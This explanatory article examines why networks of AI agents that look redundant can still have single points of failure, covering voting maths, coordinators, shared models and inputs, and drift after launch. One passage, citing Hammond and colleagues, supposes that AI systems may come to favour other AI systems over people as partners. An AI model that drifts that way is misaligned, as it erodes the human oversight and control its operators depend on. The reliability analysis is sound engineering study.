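# Hidden single points of failure in apparently redundant networks of AI agents

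## Redundancy and single points of failure in a network of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act on the results in a loop. An agent network consists of several agents that pass each other tasks, messages or results. People who build these networks often add redundancy, which means including more than one component that can do the same job, so that the network still works if one fails. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole network fail. A network can appear redundant and still have one.

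*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides the agent's loop into three steps. The agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, then starts again. The model does the planning. The software around it, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. Two copies of one design running at the same time count as two agents. A link between agents is any channel through which one affects another, so shared files and messages are both links.

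Networks like this are still fairly rare outside software development. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that most had several agents but few had connected them on purpose. Coding tools were the main exception. These findings cover only a selection of firms at one time, but because connected networks are so uncommon, much of the evidence on how they fail comes from experiments.

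### The common shapes

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's shape as a set of links between pairs of agents that can exchange messages. In an independent network, each agent is linked only to an aggregator that gathers the outputs. In a star, each worker is linked only to a coordinator, an agent that assigns work and assembles the results. In a mesh, every agent is linked to every other, so ten agents need 45 links. The paper has no separate category for the chain, in which each agent passes its result to the next.

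In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini described something close to an independent network. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The copies had no coordinator, sent no messages and shared only a code repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a folder, did the work, merged its changes with those of the other agents and deleted the file. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the kernel of the Linux operating system, its core.

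Compiling the kernel is one giant task rather than hundreds of small ones, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes. As a result, sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent hit different bugs in the rest.

The insurer Allianz runs a system of agents that is close to a chain. Its Project Nemo, live in Australia since July 2025, handles claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a planner agent starts the work, a coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent looks for a matching storm, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud and a payout agent works out the sum. The payout agent reports back to the planner, so the system is not a pure chain. An audit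 agent then writes up the decisions for a human, who decides whether to pay. A seventh agent oversees data security. Later figures in Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* show that processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from about seven days to less than one.

Each of Nemo's agents has its own job, and Allianz mentions no backups. Without backups, a failure at any stage can stop the whole chain. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a report from a user of Flowise, an open-source tool for wiring agents together, whose chain stopped at its first agent.

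The Research feature of Anthropic's Claude was an example of a star in June 2025, when Anthropic described it in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent read the question, saved a plan and created perhaps three to five subagents, which searched in parallel. It read their results, decided whether to send out more subagents, and passed the findings to another agent that added citations. Kim and colleagues note that a star has a bottleneck at its coordinator. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that the workers generally cannot see the full task, so a coordinator that divides it badly spoils all the work that follows. In Anthropic's system, one slow subagent could also block everything, because the lead agent waited for each batch to finish.

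Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an experimental feature called agent teams, off by default, that resembles a mesh. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, teammates message each other directly by name and can pick tasks off a shared list. The team still has a lead, so it is what Kim and colleagues call a hybrid, a star with extra links between the workers. If a teammate fails, the user can start a replacement, but the lead is fixed for the life of the session and no teammate can take over from it. A diagram of who can message whom would show a mesh with no obvious centre, and would not show that the lead can't be replaced.

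### Stopping and being wrong

Whether a network survives the loss of an agent depends on what "loss" means. Computer engineers have established terms for this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant, and many errors never reach the user.

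A hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. A manufacturer's forecasting agent is good at predicting demand from market trends but unreliable at reading charts. This weakness is a fault, which stays dormant until the agent has to read a chart. The agent then makes an error by reading "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. It fails when it passes that number to the purchasing agent, which accepts the forecast and places rush orders for enough materials for 105,000 units. Since each component is itself a system, the forecasting agent's failure is only a fault at the level of the network. The network as a whole fails only if nothing catches the wrong number before the orders go out.

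Avižienis and colleagues count no service at all as a form of incorrect service, so an agent that stops has failed, just like one that gives wrong output. A stopped agent usually leaves a trace, such as a timeout, an error code or a missing file. In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate whose turn ends on a server error automatically sends the error text to the lead. Wrong output may instead be a silent failure, which raises no error and looks like normal work. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent networks, gives the example of a task that goes to the wrong agent and still comes back with a plausible-looking response.

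A backup that takes over when an agent stops may do nothing when the agent keeps running but produces wrong output. If the manufacturer had kept a spare forecasting agent on standby, it would have sat idle, because the first agent never stopped. A fallback can even hide a failure that would otherwise be visible. A network that swaps in a weaker model during an outage will keep answering, perhaps less well, and users will see no sign of the change. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calls for networks to survive outages "without silently degrading correctness".

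### Four kinds of redundancy

Replicas are agents that receive the same task so that a voter, which may be an agent or a few lines of code, can combine their answers into one. *Multi-Agent System for Orchestrating Retrieval and Multimodal Reasoning in Cloud Environments* (2026) describes a typical design, in which equivalent agents receive the same inputs, cannot see one another's reasoning, and may run on different models. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) relies on a similar assumption, that redundancy and consensus will increase reliability more than improving the individual agent will. With three replicas and a rule that two must match, the network can tolerate one crashed replica or one wrong answer, provided the other two replicas are right and agree. It cannot tolerate a crash and a wrong answer at the same time, or outvote two replicas that make the same mistake. Voting also works only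 if the answers can be matched, which is easy for dates but hard for essays.

**Standby substitutes.** A standby does nothing until the working agent fails, so it uses few resources, but something has to detect the failure and make the switch. A standby can also lack context. In Claude Code, for example, a replacement teammate loads the project's files and the lead's starting instructions but not the lead's conversation history, so it misses anything the lead leaves out of those instructions. A standby offers no protection against an agent that is confidently wrong unless a separate check catches the mistake.

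Agents with **overlapping skills** do different work but can take over each other's tasks. In Carlini's compiler network, any agent could claim any open task. He once saw an agent kill its own loop by accident. In a network of sixteen, the others can carry on, but a task file left behind by the dead agent could keep them from taking over its unfinished job until someone deletes the file. Overlapping skills protect fairly well against an agent stopping, but they protect against wrong output only if a second agent has some reason to look at finished work.

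When two agents check the same output against the same standard, the rule for combining their verdicts determines which failure they guard against. If either can approve the output, the network keeps running when one reviewer stops, but bad work gets through if just one of them misses the problem. If both must approve, bad work gets through only when both miss the problem, but one stopped reviewer halts the network.

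A team with several reviewers may still lack redundancy if each reviewer checks for something different. Anthropic's documentation for agent teams suggests assigning three reviewers to a code change, with separate responsibility for security, performance and test coverage so that their work doesn't overlap. If the security reviewer fails, the team still has two reviewers, but neither is assigned to security.

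### What hides a single point of failure

Whether a component is a single point of failure depends on what counts as the network failing. Avižienis and colleagues allow for partial failure, in which a system enters a degraded mode but still provides some of the services people need. If Nemo's fraud agent went down, the remaining agents could in principle send claims to the human with a note that no fraud check had been done. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what Allianz would accept. Likewise, an agent is integral if the network cannot do its job acceptably without it, whatever the agent's official role. The kind of failure also matters, because a component may be a single point of failure when it produces wrong output but harmless when it stops.

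A single point of failure is hidden when the design appears to have a substitute for it. Often the substitute depends on the same thing as the original, so both fail together, which engineers call a shared-cause failure. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that the assumption behind redundancy does not hold when agents share a model. In other cases, the substitute cannot take over because nothing detects the failure or because it lacks information the first agent had.

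Some critical parts of a network are easy to overlook because they are not agents. In Carlini's network, sixteen agents claimed tasks and merged their work through one shared repository. Losing it would have left all sixteen without a place to do either, a risk that can't be found by counting agents. A voter, a document store or the company that serves the model can be a single point of failure in the same way.

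An agent can also become more important after the network has been designed. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI systems may come to favour other AI systems over people as partners because they are quicker, cheaper or more available, and that some systems could become more central than anyone intended. They describe this as a risk but do not measure it in a working agent network. Their comparison with electricity grids is still useful, because the power lines most likely to bring down a grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. Similarly, an agent whose role seems minor may be the one that all the others depend on.

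### An example network

The following example is a small hypothetical network of AI agents that uses a store of contracts to answer questions such as when a lease ends.

| Part | Job | Runs on |
|---|---|---|
| C | Coordinator; assigns the work | Model provider Q |
| D | Retrieval agent; supplies the documents to E1, E2 and E3 | Model provider Q |
| E1 | Extractor; finds the answer in the documents | Model provider P |
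| E2 | Extractor; same task as E1 | Model provider P |
| E3 | Extractor; same task as E1 | Model provider Q |
| V | Voter; passes an answer on if at least two extractors match | Plain code, no model |
| R1 | Reviewer; may approve the answer | Model provider P |
| R2 | Reviewer; may approve the answer | Model provider Q |

A question goes to C, which assigns the work. D fetches the relevant contracts and gives the same documents to all three extractors. Each extractor reads them separately and returns an answer to V. If two answers match, V sends that answer to the reviewers, and approval from either R1 or R2 is enough to release it.

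This network appears sturdy because five of the seven agents have at least one other agent with the same job, the vote needs only two answers out of three, and the work runs on two model providers. We can check which parts it can lose, one at a time, and still release a correct answer. We first consider what happens if a part stops, then what happens if it keeps running but gives wrong output, and finally what happens if P or Q itself fails.

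## The case that more agents, or a coordinator that checks them, make a network reliable

Many engineers would defend the design of the example network. Some would argue that if one extractor misreads a lease, the other two will probably read it correctly and outvote it. Others would argue that a coordinator that sees all the work can catch a mistake before it reaches the user. Simple mathematics supports each argument, as long as its assumptions hold.

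### The arithmetic of voting

Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, set out the argument for the common belief that redundancy makes agent networks robust, though they doubt that this always holds.

The vote in the example network is a simple case. Let p be the probability that an extractor fails to return the right answer, either because it stops or because it makes a mistake. Assume that p is the same for all three extractors, and that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. The voter needs two matching answers, so the vote fails if exactly two extractors fail or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that a given pair fails while the third extractor succeeds is p²(1 − p). The chance that all three fail is p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

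3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each of three extractors independently fails 10% of the time, the chance that at least two fail is 2.7% + 0.1%, or 2.8%. With five extractors and a majority rule, at least three have to fail. If p is the chance that each one fails, the probability of that is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, or about 0.9%. The chance of releasing a wrong answer is lower still, because extractors that make different mistakes don't match, and the voter then releases nothing.

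| Failure rate of one agent | Three replicas | Five replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Voting among three replicas cuts a 1% failure rate by a factor of more than thirty, but a 40% rate by only about an eighth. Above 50%, voting increases the failure rate, because most of the replicas will usually be wrong.

The general result dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) explains, if each voter is better than chance and votes independently, a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. (The same paper finds that real panels of AI judges fall well short of this, because their errors overlap.)

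Tian and colleagues also give a bound for larger groups. If k replicas have an average error rate e below one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2k(½ − e)²)

For e = 10% this is exp(−0.32k), so each extra replica cuts the bound by about 27%. The bound is loose for small groups. With five replicas it is 20%, while the true figure is 0.9%. With 25 replicas it falls to 0.03%. It falls much more slowly when the agents are less accurate. At an error rate of 40%, even a hundred replicas only bring it down to about 14%.

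This arithmetic also supports an economic argument. *The Six Sigma Agent* calculates that a majority vote among five replicas, each with a 5% error rate, will be wrong about 0.12% of the time, which beats a single agent with a 1% error rate. If the weaker model costs less than a fifth as much as the stronger one, the group is both cheaper and more reliable. *EMS* (2026) reduces the cost further by having agents vote one after another and stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. If the first three of five replicas agree, the other two don't have to run.

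Software engineers used voting before anyone applied it to AI agents. In N-version programming, a long-used method, several teams write the same program independently and a voter compares the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats a classic experiment on this method with AI agents instead of human teams, and finds that majority voting made the programs more reliable on average, even though some of them shared faults. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, an influential early voting method for language models, in 2022. It samples several lines of reasoning from one model and keeps the most common answer. According to *The Six Sigma Agent*, this raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

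### A million steps without an error

The most striking result from voting so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which a system called MAKER solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi without an error. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg in between, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from Cognizant, whose AI lab built MAKER, says Apple researchers had found that leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take only 255 moves.

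MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent's instructions contain the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the agent returns the next move and the resulting position. At least three copies of the agent do this for every move, and MAKER keeps adding copies until one answer leads every other by three votes. The position from the winning answer then goes to the agents for the next move.

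MAKER also discards any reply that breaks the required format or exceeds 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). About one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. A long reply to such a simple question usually meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and they completed the puzzle without a single error.

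The required lead of three votes comes from a formula. In the worst case, every wrong reply proposes the same wrong move. If each reply is wrong with probability p, the wrong move wins the race to a lead of k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at one in 1,000 and a lead of two, the chance of an error on each move is about one in a million, which leaves a 65% chance of at least one error over a million moves. With a lead of three, the chance per move drops to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle drops to about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a far longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

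Splitting the task into single moves matters as much as the voting. If each agent had to produce a hundred moves, a vote would compare whole sequences, and if errors were common, two replicas would rarely produce the same correct sequence. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

The experiment supports the claim that voting can remove random errors almost completely, which is narrower than Cognizant's conclusion that the future may lie in "designing smarter, distributed systems that simply do not fail". Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini attempt the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. If the model had been getting particular moves wrong every time, those errors would have appeared in both runs. But at around one error per 1,000 moves, each run would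 have contained only about ten errors, so the test could easily have missed a weaker tendency for the same moves to go wrong.

The full run did turn up linked errors. When MAKER's rules for discarding replies were relaxed, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. One move, for no apparent reason, needed 18 votes before the right answer was far enough ahead. So the success depended partly on discarding suspicious replies, not only on counting votes.

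The puzzle also suited the method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and the voter could check whether two answers matched exactly. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the agents had to work out how to split up the problem themselves. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication answers are also easy to compare.

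Every agent in the million-move run also used the same model from the same provider. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini over an open model with a lower projected cost because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the alternative's host. Voting could correct a wrong move but could not have kept the run going through a long outage at OpenAI.

### A coordinator that catches errors

Voting requires several agents to do the same job, but many networks divide the work among their agents, so each added agent adds another way for the job to fail. If three agents each fail 10% of the time, and they answer the same question and vote, the group fails only 2.8% of the time. If each agent instead handles a different part of one job, and the job needs all three parts, the job fails 27.1% of the time.

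People who trust coordinators answer that a coordinator can notice things no worker can, because it receives all the workers' results and knows what the whole task was. Suppose two agents write different sections of a financial report, and one gives the year's revenue as $40 million while the other gives it as $4 million. Neither agent has any reason to suspect a problem, but the coordinator can see that the figures conflict and send the sections back.

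Kim and colleagues call this kind of checkpoint a "validation bottleneck", which intercepts errors before the coordinator combines the results. Although a bottleneck is usually a weakness, this design uses one deliberately so that errors can't reach the user without passing through it. In their experiments, errors spread less in networks with a coordinator than in networks of independent agents.

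Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a comparison of agent software with the networks that regulate genes, puts the idea into a formula. Suppose a job consists of n subtasks, each agent gets its subtask wrong with probability p, and one surviving error is enough to spoil the job. Without a check, every subtask has to go right, so the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now add a coordinator that detects a share d of the errors and removes them. An error survives only if it occurs and the coordinator misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). The job then fails with probability

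1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If a job has five subtasks, each with a 2% error rate, it fails without a check with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the error rate per subtask drops to 0.5%, and the job fails with probability 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. When errors are rare, a coordinator that catches a fraction d of them divides the job's failure rate by roughly 1/(1 − d), which is four in this case.

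By the same formula, a coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors still leaves a job with five subtasks slightly less reliable than one agent doing a single subtask. To match the 2% failure rate of a single subtask, the coordinator would have to catch about 80% of the errors with five subtasks and about 95% with 20. A coordinator that is good enough for a small network may therefore not be good enough for a large one.

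Banu assumes that every detected error gets fixed. In practice, the coordinator has to act on the error, usually by asking an agent to try again. The assumption makes little difference if the second attempt is independent of the first. If the coordinator sends work back until it finds nothing wrong, the five-part job still fails about 2.5% of the time. But if the agent repeats its mistake every time, the coordinator will either let it through eventually or never finish the job.

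Banu advises using a reviewer or coordinator wherever several workers can each introduce a costly error, because the gain comes "from visibility and suppression, not from agent count alone". But someone has to measure d for each network. Banu warns against taking its value from the results of Kim and colleagues, which average over many different tasks and designs.

A network can use both methods. If three replicas vote on each of the five subtasks, the error rate per subtask falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the job fails about 0.6% of the time. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the remaining errors would bring this down to about 0.15%, though errors that survive a vote may well be harder to spot than others. This takes fifteen workers and a coordinator instead of five workers. Designers can use fewer agents by replicating only the most important ones, as researchers proposed for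 earlier kinds of agent software.

### When the assumptions are reasonable

Both calculations assume that errors are independent. This assumption fairly describes the random variation between runs of a language model. A model normally picks each token partly by chance, so it can get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) call the setting in which independent agents vote on one answer "real and important", and say that some multiple-choice benchmark questions fit it. Independence is much less plausible when the question is misleading or when the agents learned the same falsehood in training.

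Even a small correlation between replicas' errors can make them much less reliable as a group. *The Six Sigma Agent* aims for 3.4 errors per million actions, which thirteen independent replicas with a 5% error rate would achieve. It also gives a formula for correlated errors, where a correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the replicas always fail together. Because of an algebra mistake, the paper wrongly concludes from this formula that eleven replicas could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the target. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 for agents built on different families of models. At that level, its formula allows an error rate of 0.4%, or about 4,000 per million, which is less than a tenth of a single agent's rate but more than a thousand times the target.

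Voting also requires **a reliable voter**. If the voter fails 1% of the time, the network will fail about 1% of the time however many replicas it has. Assuming that the voter is reliable is reasonable when a few lines of code can compare the answers, but harder to defend when the answers are free text. The voter in *The Six Sigma Agent* converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups the answers with similar numbers, and has a language model choose the best answer from the largest group. This lets "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. But it could also group together two contract clauses that differ only by the word "not", and the language model that makes the final choice can make mistakes.

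The calculation for coordinators assumes that the coordinator catches errors at a steady rate and adds none of its own. If the coordinator in the five-part job also spoils more than about 7% of jobs, by dividing the task badly or "correcting" work that was right, the network would do better without it.

A check is most plausibly sound when software can verify the subtasks' answers. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik study networks in which a check may time out or give no verdict, but never approves anything wrong. Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step three. Suppose agents have confirmed the first two steps, and the first three together fail a check. The mistake must then be in step three, even if the agent assigned to it never replied. A sound check can therefore make up for a missing agent as well as catch a wrong one.

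Proof checkers such as Lean, which verifies formal mathematics, come close to this ideal. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite Hilbert, a system with four roles built around Lean, which solved 99.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics. Software tests are a weaker check, since code can pass a fixed set of tests and still be wrong. A coordinator that only reads the workers' reports and judges whether they look right is weaker still, and the theory does not cover messages that are confidently wrong.

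Finally, both calculations assume **correct shared input**. They count only the errors agents make after the work reaches them. This is reasonable when the input is fixed and someone has already checked it, as with the starting position of a puzzle or a contract the user uploads. In the example network, all three extractors depend on whatever D retrieves. If D fetches an old version of the lease, they can all read it perfectly, agree and return the wrong date.

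## The case that redundancy can be only apparent

The example network fails on the old lease even though none of the three extractors does anything wrong. People who distrust agent counts think this is typical. They argue that replicas mostly guard against errors that arise inside one agent, such as an unlucky run of the model, while all the replicas still depend on something that has no substitute. Hammond and colleagues make part of this case. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, make most of the rest in a 2025 report. They accept that voting can correct individual errors, but they dispute the inference from "several agents did this" to "this was checked several times".

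### A job that only one agent can do

Hidden dependence arises most simply when only one agent fills a role. A company might run twenty agents but have only one that handles payroll. Reid and colleagues advise analysts to look for capabilities that have no backup, and to be especially thorough in testing the agents that provide them. They also point out that organisations build networks largely to have specialised agents, so roles filled by a single agent are a normal result of the design.

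Agents that look alike may not be able to replace each other. If the payroll agent and the recruitment agent run on the same model, either could in principle work out someone's pay. But if only the payroll agent has a login to the payroll system, the recruitment agent can't replace it.

*PANDA* (2026), a design for fault-tolerant agent networks, addresses this by counting spares for each capability instead of counting agents. The designer sets a number for each capability, and the system recruits that many agents with it. Agents periodically ping each other. If one doesn't answer, its subtask goes to a teammate with the same capability or to a new recruit.

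This is a sensible fix for missing workers, but a ping doesn't detect an agent that is still running but confidently wrong. The count doesn't record whether two agents with the same capability also share a model or a data source. In a star network, the coordinator needs separate protection. *PANDA* suggests saving the plan and its progress to another agent so that the work can restart from there. This matters if *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) is right that the fragility of such networks comes mainly from the coordinator.

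### One source for every replica

*Multi-Agent System for Orchestrating Retrieval and Multimodal Reasoning in Cloud Environments* describes interchangeable agents that all receive the same inputs. It justifies this redundancy by citing random model behaviour, partial execution failures and temporary drops in performance. These faults can affect one agent without affecting the others, but a wrong input affects them all.

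*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about pipelines. If an upstream agent passes on a result that is wrong but well formed, adding copies of the last agent does not correct the error. The copies may even make it look more credible, since several agents now repeat it.

Agents further down the line often can't repair the damage, because they never saw the original. In an illustration by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles and tried to answer the questions after each rewrite. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Current models would probably lose facts more slowly, but a better model doing the eighth rewrite still couldn't recover a figure lost in the third.

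The shared source could be an agent, but it could also be a document store, a search index or a customer record that someone typed in wrongly. In each case, the network diagram shows several parallel agents that all take input from one source.

### The voter's floor

An arrow also leads out of all of them, to the voter. Tunctürk and colleagues call the rule that combines the answers a single point of failure and give a formula for its effect. Let v be the voter's failure rate and F the rate at which the replicas jointly fail, meaning that too few of them are right to win the vote. The voter fails with probability v, and the network fails with it. The voter works with probability 1 − v, and then the network fails only if the replicas do. So

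system failure = v + (1 − v)F

If three independent replicas each fail 10% of the time, a majority of them fails 2.8% of the time. If the voter also fails 5% of the time, the network fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7%. Adding two more replicas lowers this to 5.8%. A thousand more would bring it down to 5%, but no number of replicas can bring it below the voter's own failure rate.

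A single extractor with no vote fails 10% of the time, so on these figures the vote reduces failures only if the voter itself fails less than about 7.4% of the time.

A 5% rate is implausible for code that compares dates but plausible for a language model that judges free text. Reid and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a judge can weigh answers with more nuance than a majority vote can but is also a single point of failure. The floor therefore tends to be highest where answers are hard to compare.

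Copying the voter mostly moves the single point of failure, since something still has to combine the voters' verdicts. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending a case to a human reviewer when the agents disagree. The voter then no longer decides the hard cases, but the reviewer can also make mistakes, and won't see a case where the agents agree on a wrong answer.

The formula also applies to any other part that every answer must pass through. If v is the rate at which the retrieval agent D fetches the wrong contract, the error rate again cannot fall below v, however many extractors read D's output.

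### A shared model, prompt or provider

Even if the voter and the documents are perfect, the replicas may fail together because they are alike. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Agents built on the same or similar models tend to have the same weaknesses, so an input that causes one agent to fail may cause the others to fail too.

Tunctürk and colleagues put a number on this with a method from industrial safety engineering. It splits each agent's failures into a part with a common cause, which hits every replica at once, and a remainder that strikes each replica independently. Suppose each replica fails with probability p, and a share g of that has a common cause. The common failure then has probability

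c = gp

When it doesn't happen, each replica still fails independently with probability

r = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Dividing by 1 − c keeps each replica's total failure rate at p. The vote fails if the common failure happens, or if it doesn't and at least two of the three replicas fail anyway:

c + (1 − c)(3r²(1 − r) + r³)

If replicas fail 10% of the time and half of those failures come from a common cause, then c is 5% and r is about 5.3%. The second term of the formula adds about 0.8 percentage points, so a perfect vote still fails about 5.8% of the time, roughly twice as often as it would if the replicas failed independently.

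| Share of each replica's failures that have a common cause | Three replicas | Five replicas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Going from three replicas to five removes about two thirds of the system's failures when the replicas' failures have no common cause, but only about a ninth when half of the replicas' failures have one. In that second case, if the voter also fails 5% of the time, a system with three replicas fails about 10.5% of the time, slightly more often than one replica on its own.

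When the replicas differ in quality, the method compares the failures they share with those of the best replica. If the others fail whenever the best one fails, the vote can never be more reliable than that replica alone.

Many agents are likely to share a base model. Reid and colleagues say that developers normally use one base model throughout a network, because varied agents cost more to build and lack the convenience of a standard. Hammond and colleagues add that training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, so a small number of models will probably underlie a very large number of agents. They describe those models as critical nodes in the wider network, although a diagram of which agents message each other would not show them.

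Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Different models may have learned from much the same web text, and their makers use similar designs and similar methods of training on human feedback. The prompt is another common cause, and an easy one to overlook. Suppose the instructions to all three extractors tell them to take the end date from the first page of the lease, and a later amendment changes it. Three excellent models from three companies would all follow the instruction and all return the old date. (A shared provider adds a plainer risk, that an outage stops every agent it serves.)

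Tian and colleagues tested how overlap in training data affects a vote, using simple classifiers instead of language models. They trained each classifier on 100 examples from a standard dataset, varied how many examples the classifiers shared, and had up to 15 of them vote. With no overlap, accuracy rose steadily as the group grew. With 80% overlap, the gains shrank or levelled off. With complete overlap, the group did no better than one classifier. The experiment clearly shows that shared training data can remove the benefit of voting, but the numbers don't apply to language models, where sampling and prompts can produce different answers from the same training data.

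Mixing models helps only if the rules for combining their answers let a disagreement change the outcome. In the example network, extractors E1 and E2 run on provider P, and E3 runs on provider Q. Suppose P's model consistently misreads a certain kind of clause. E1 and E2 return the same wrong date, outvote E3, and V passes their answer on. Reviewer R1 also runs on P and may well make the same mistake. R2, which runs on Q, may object, but approval from either reviewer is enough, so the wrong date can go out even when both agents on Q have it right.

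### Why agreement can hide the fault

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which five agents guard a bank against fraud. One monitors transactions, and the others analyse patterns, score risk, check compliance and generate alerts. All five are versions of one base model, though their different jobs make them look like five layers of defence. Fraudsters find wording that the model consistently misclassifies, and all five agents let the transactions through. The system reports high confidence because every agent agrees, and the losses continue until human auditors notice the pattern.

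Gradient Institute's later explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, sums up the problem: "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". Anyone who watches the agents' outputs sees several checks reach the same conclusion, which is what a healthy network would also produce.

The shared-cause formula shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose three replicas each give a wrong answer 10% of the time and, in the worst case, their wrong answers always match. If their errors are independent, all three agree on about 73% of questions, and about one unanimous answer in 730 is wrong. If half their errors have a common cause, about one unanimous answer in 17 is wrong. But the replicas also agree more often, on about 86% of questions, so a manager who tracked the agreement rate would think the network had improved.

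Gradient Institute therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign. This is hard to act on, because agents also agree when the answer is clear. Reid and colleagues propose a better check, which is to give the agents test cases with known answers, including kinds of fraud that are new to them, and see whether they all miss the same ones. This check works only where somebody knows the right answers independently of the agents.

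Agents can also reach false agreement by influencing one another. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and treat it separately from monoculture because it arises during the conversation rather than from how the agents were built. One agent states a mistake fluently, a second accepts it, and a third then faces what looks like a consensus. Voting can also produce false agreement if the agents see each other's votes before casting their own. Hiding the answers until everyone has voted prevents this, but it doesn't correct a blind spot that the agents share.

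### Drift after launch

All the routes described so far exist when a network starts running, so a careful designer could in principle find them. The risk Hammond and colleagues raise develops later, as agents favour quick, cheap or compatible partners. This can lead to what network scientists call preferential attachment, in which the members with the most connections attract the most new ones.

Suppose a network has two equally good retrieval agents, but one usually answers a second sooner. The coordinator starts sending the faster agent more of the work. Other agents adapt to the format of its results, and its memory fills with useful context. The slower agent gets fewer requests, so nobody notices when its access to the document store eventually expires. The network then has only one working retrieval agent, although its diagram still shows two.

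A simulated market provides evidence for the first step in this story, a preference for partners that respond quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and, with every model tested, strongly favoured whichever business sent its proposal first. They chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and the third almost never, which typically gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. By contrast, businesses' order in the search results barely affected the leading models. This shows a strong preference for speed among the models of 2025, but it doesn't show drift, because the market was static and the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases.

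Agents can also favour well-connected partners. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) compared several rules for adding links to a growing network. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the links, some nodes became very well connected, and the network resembled one built by always choosing the best-connected candidates available. Ordinary preferential attachment, which only makes those candidates more likely to be chosen, produced less concentration.

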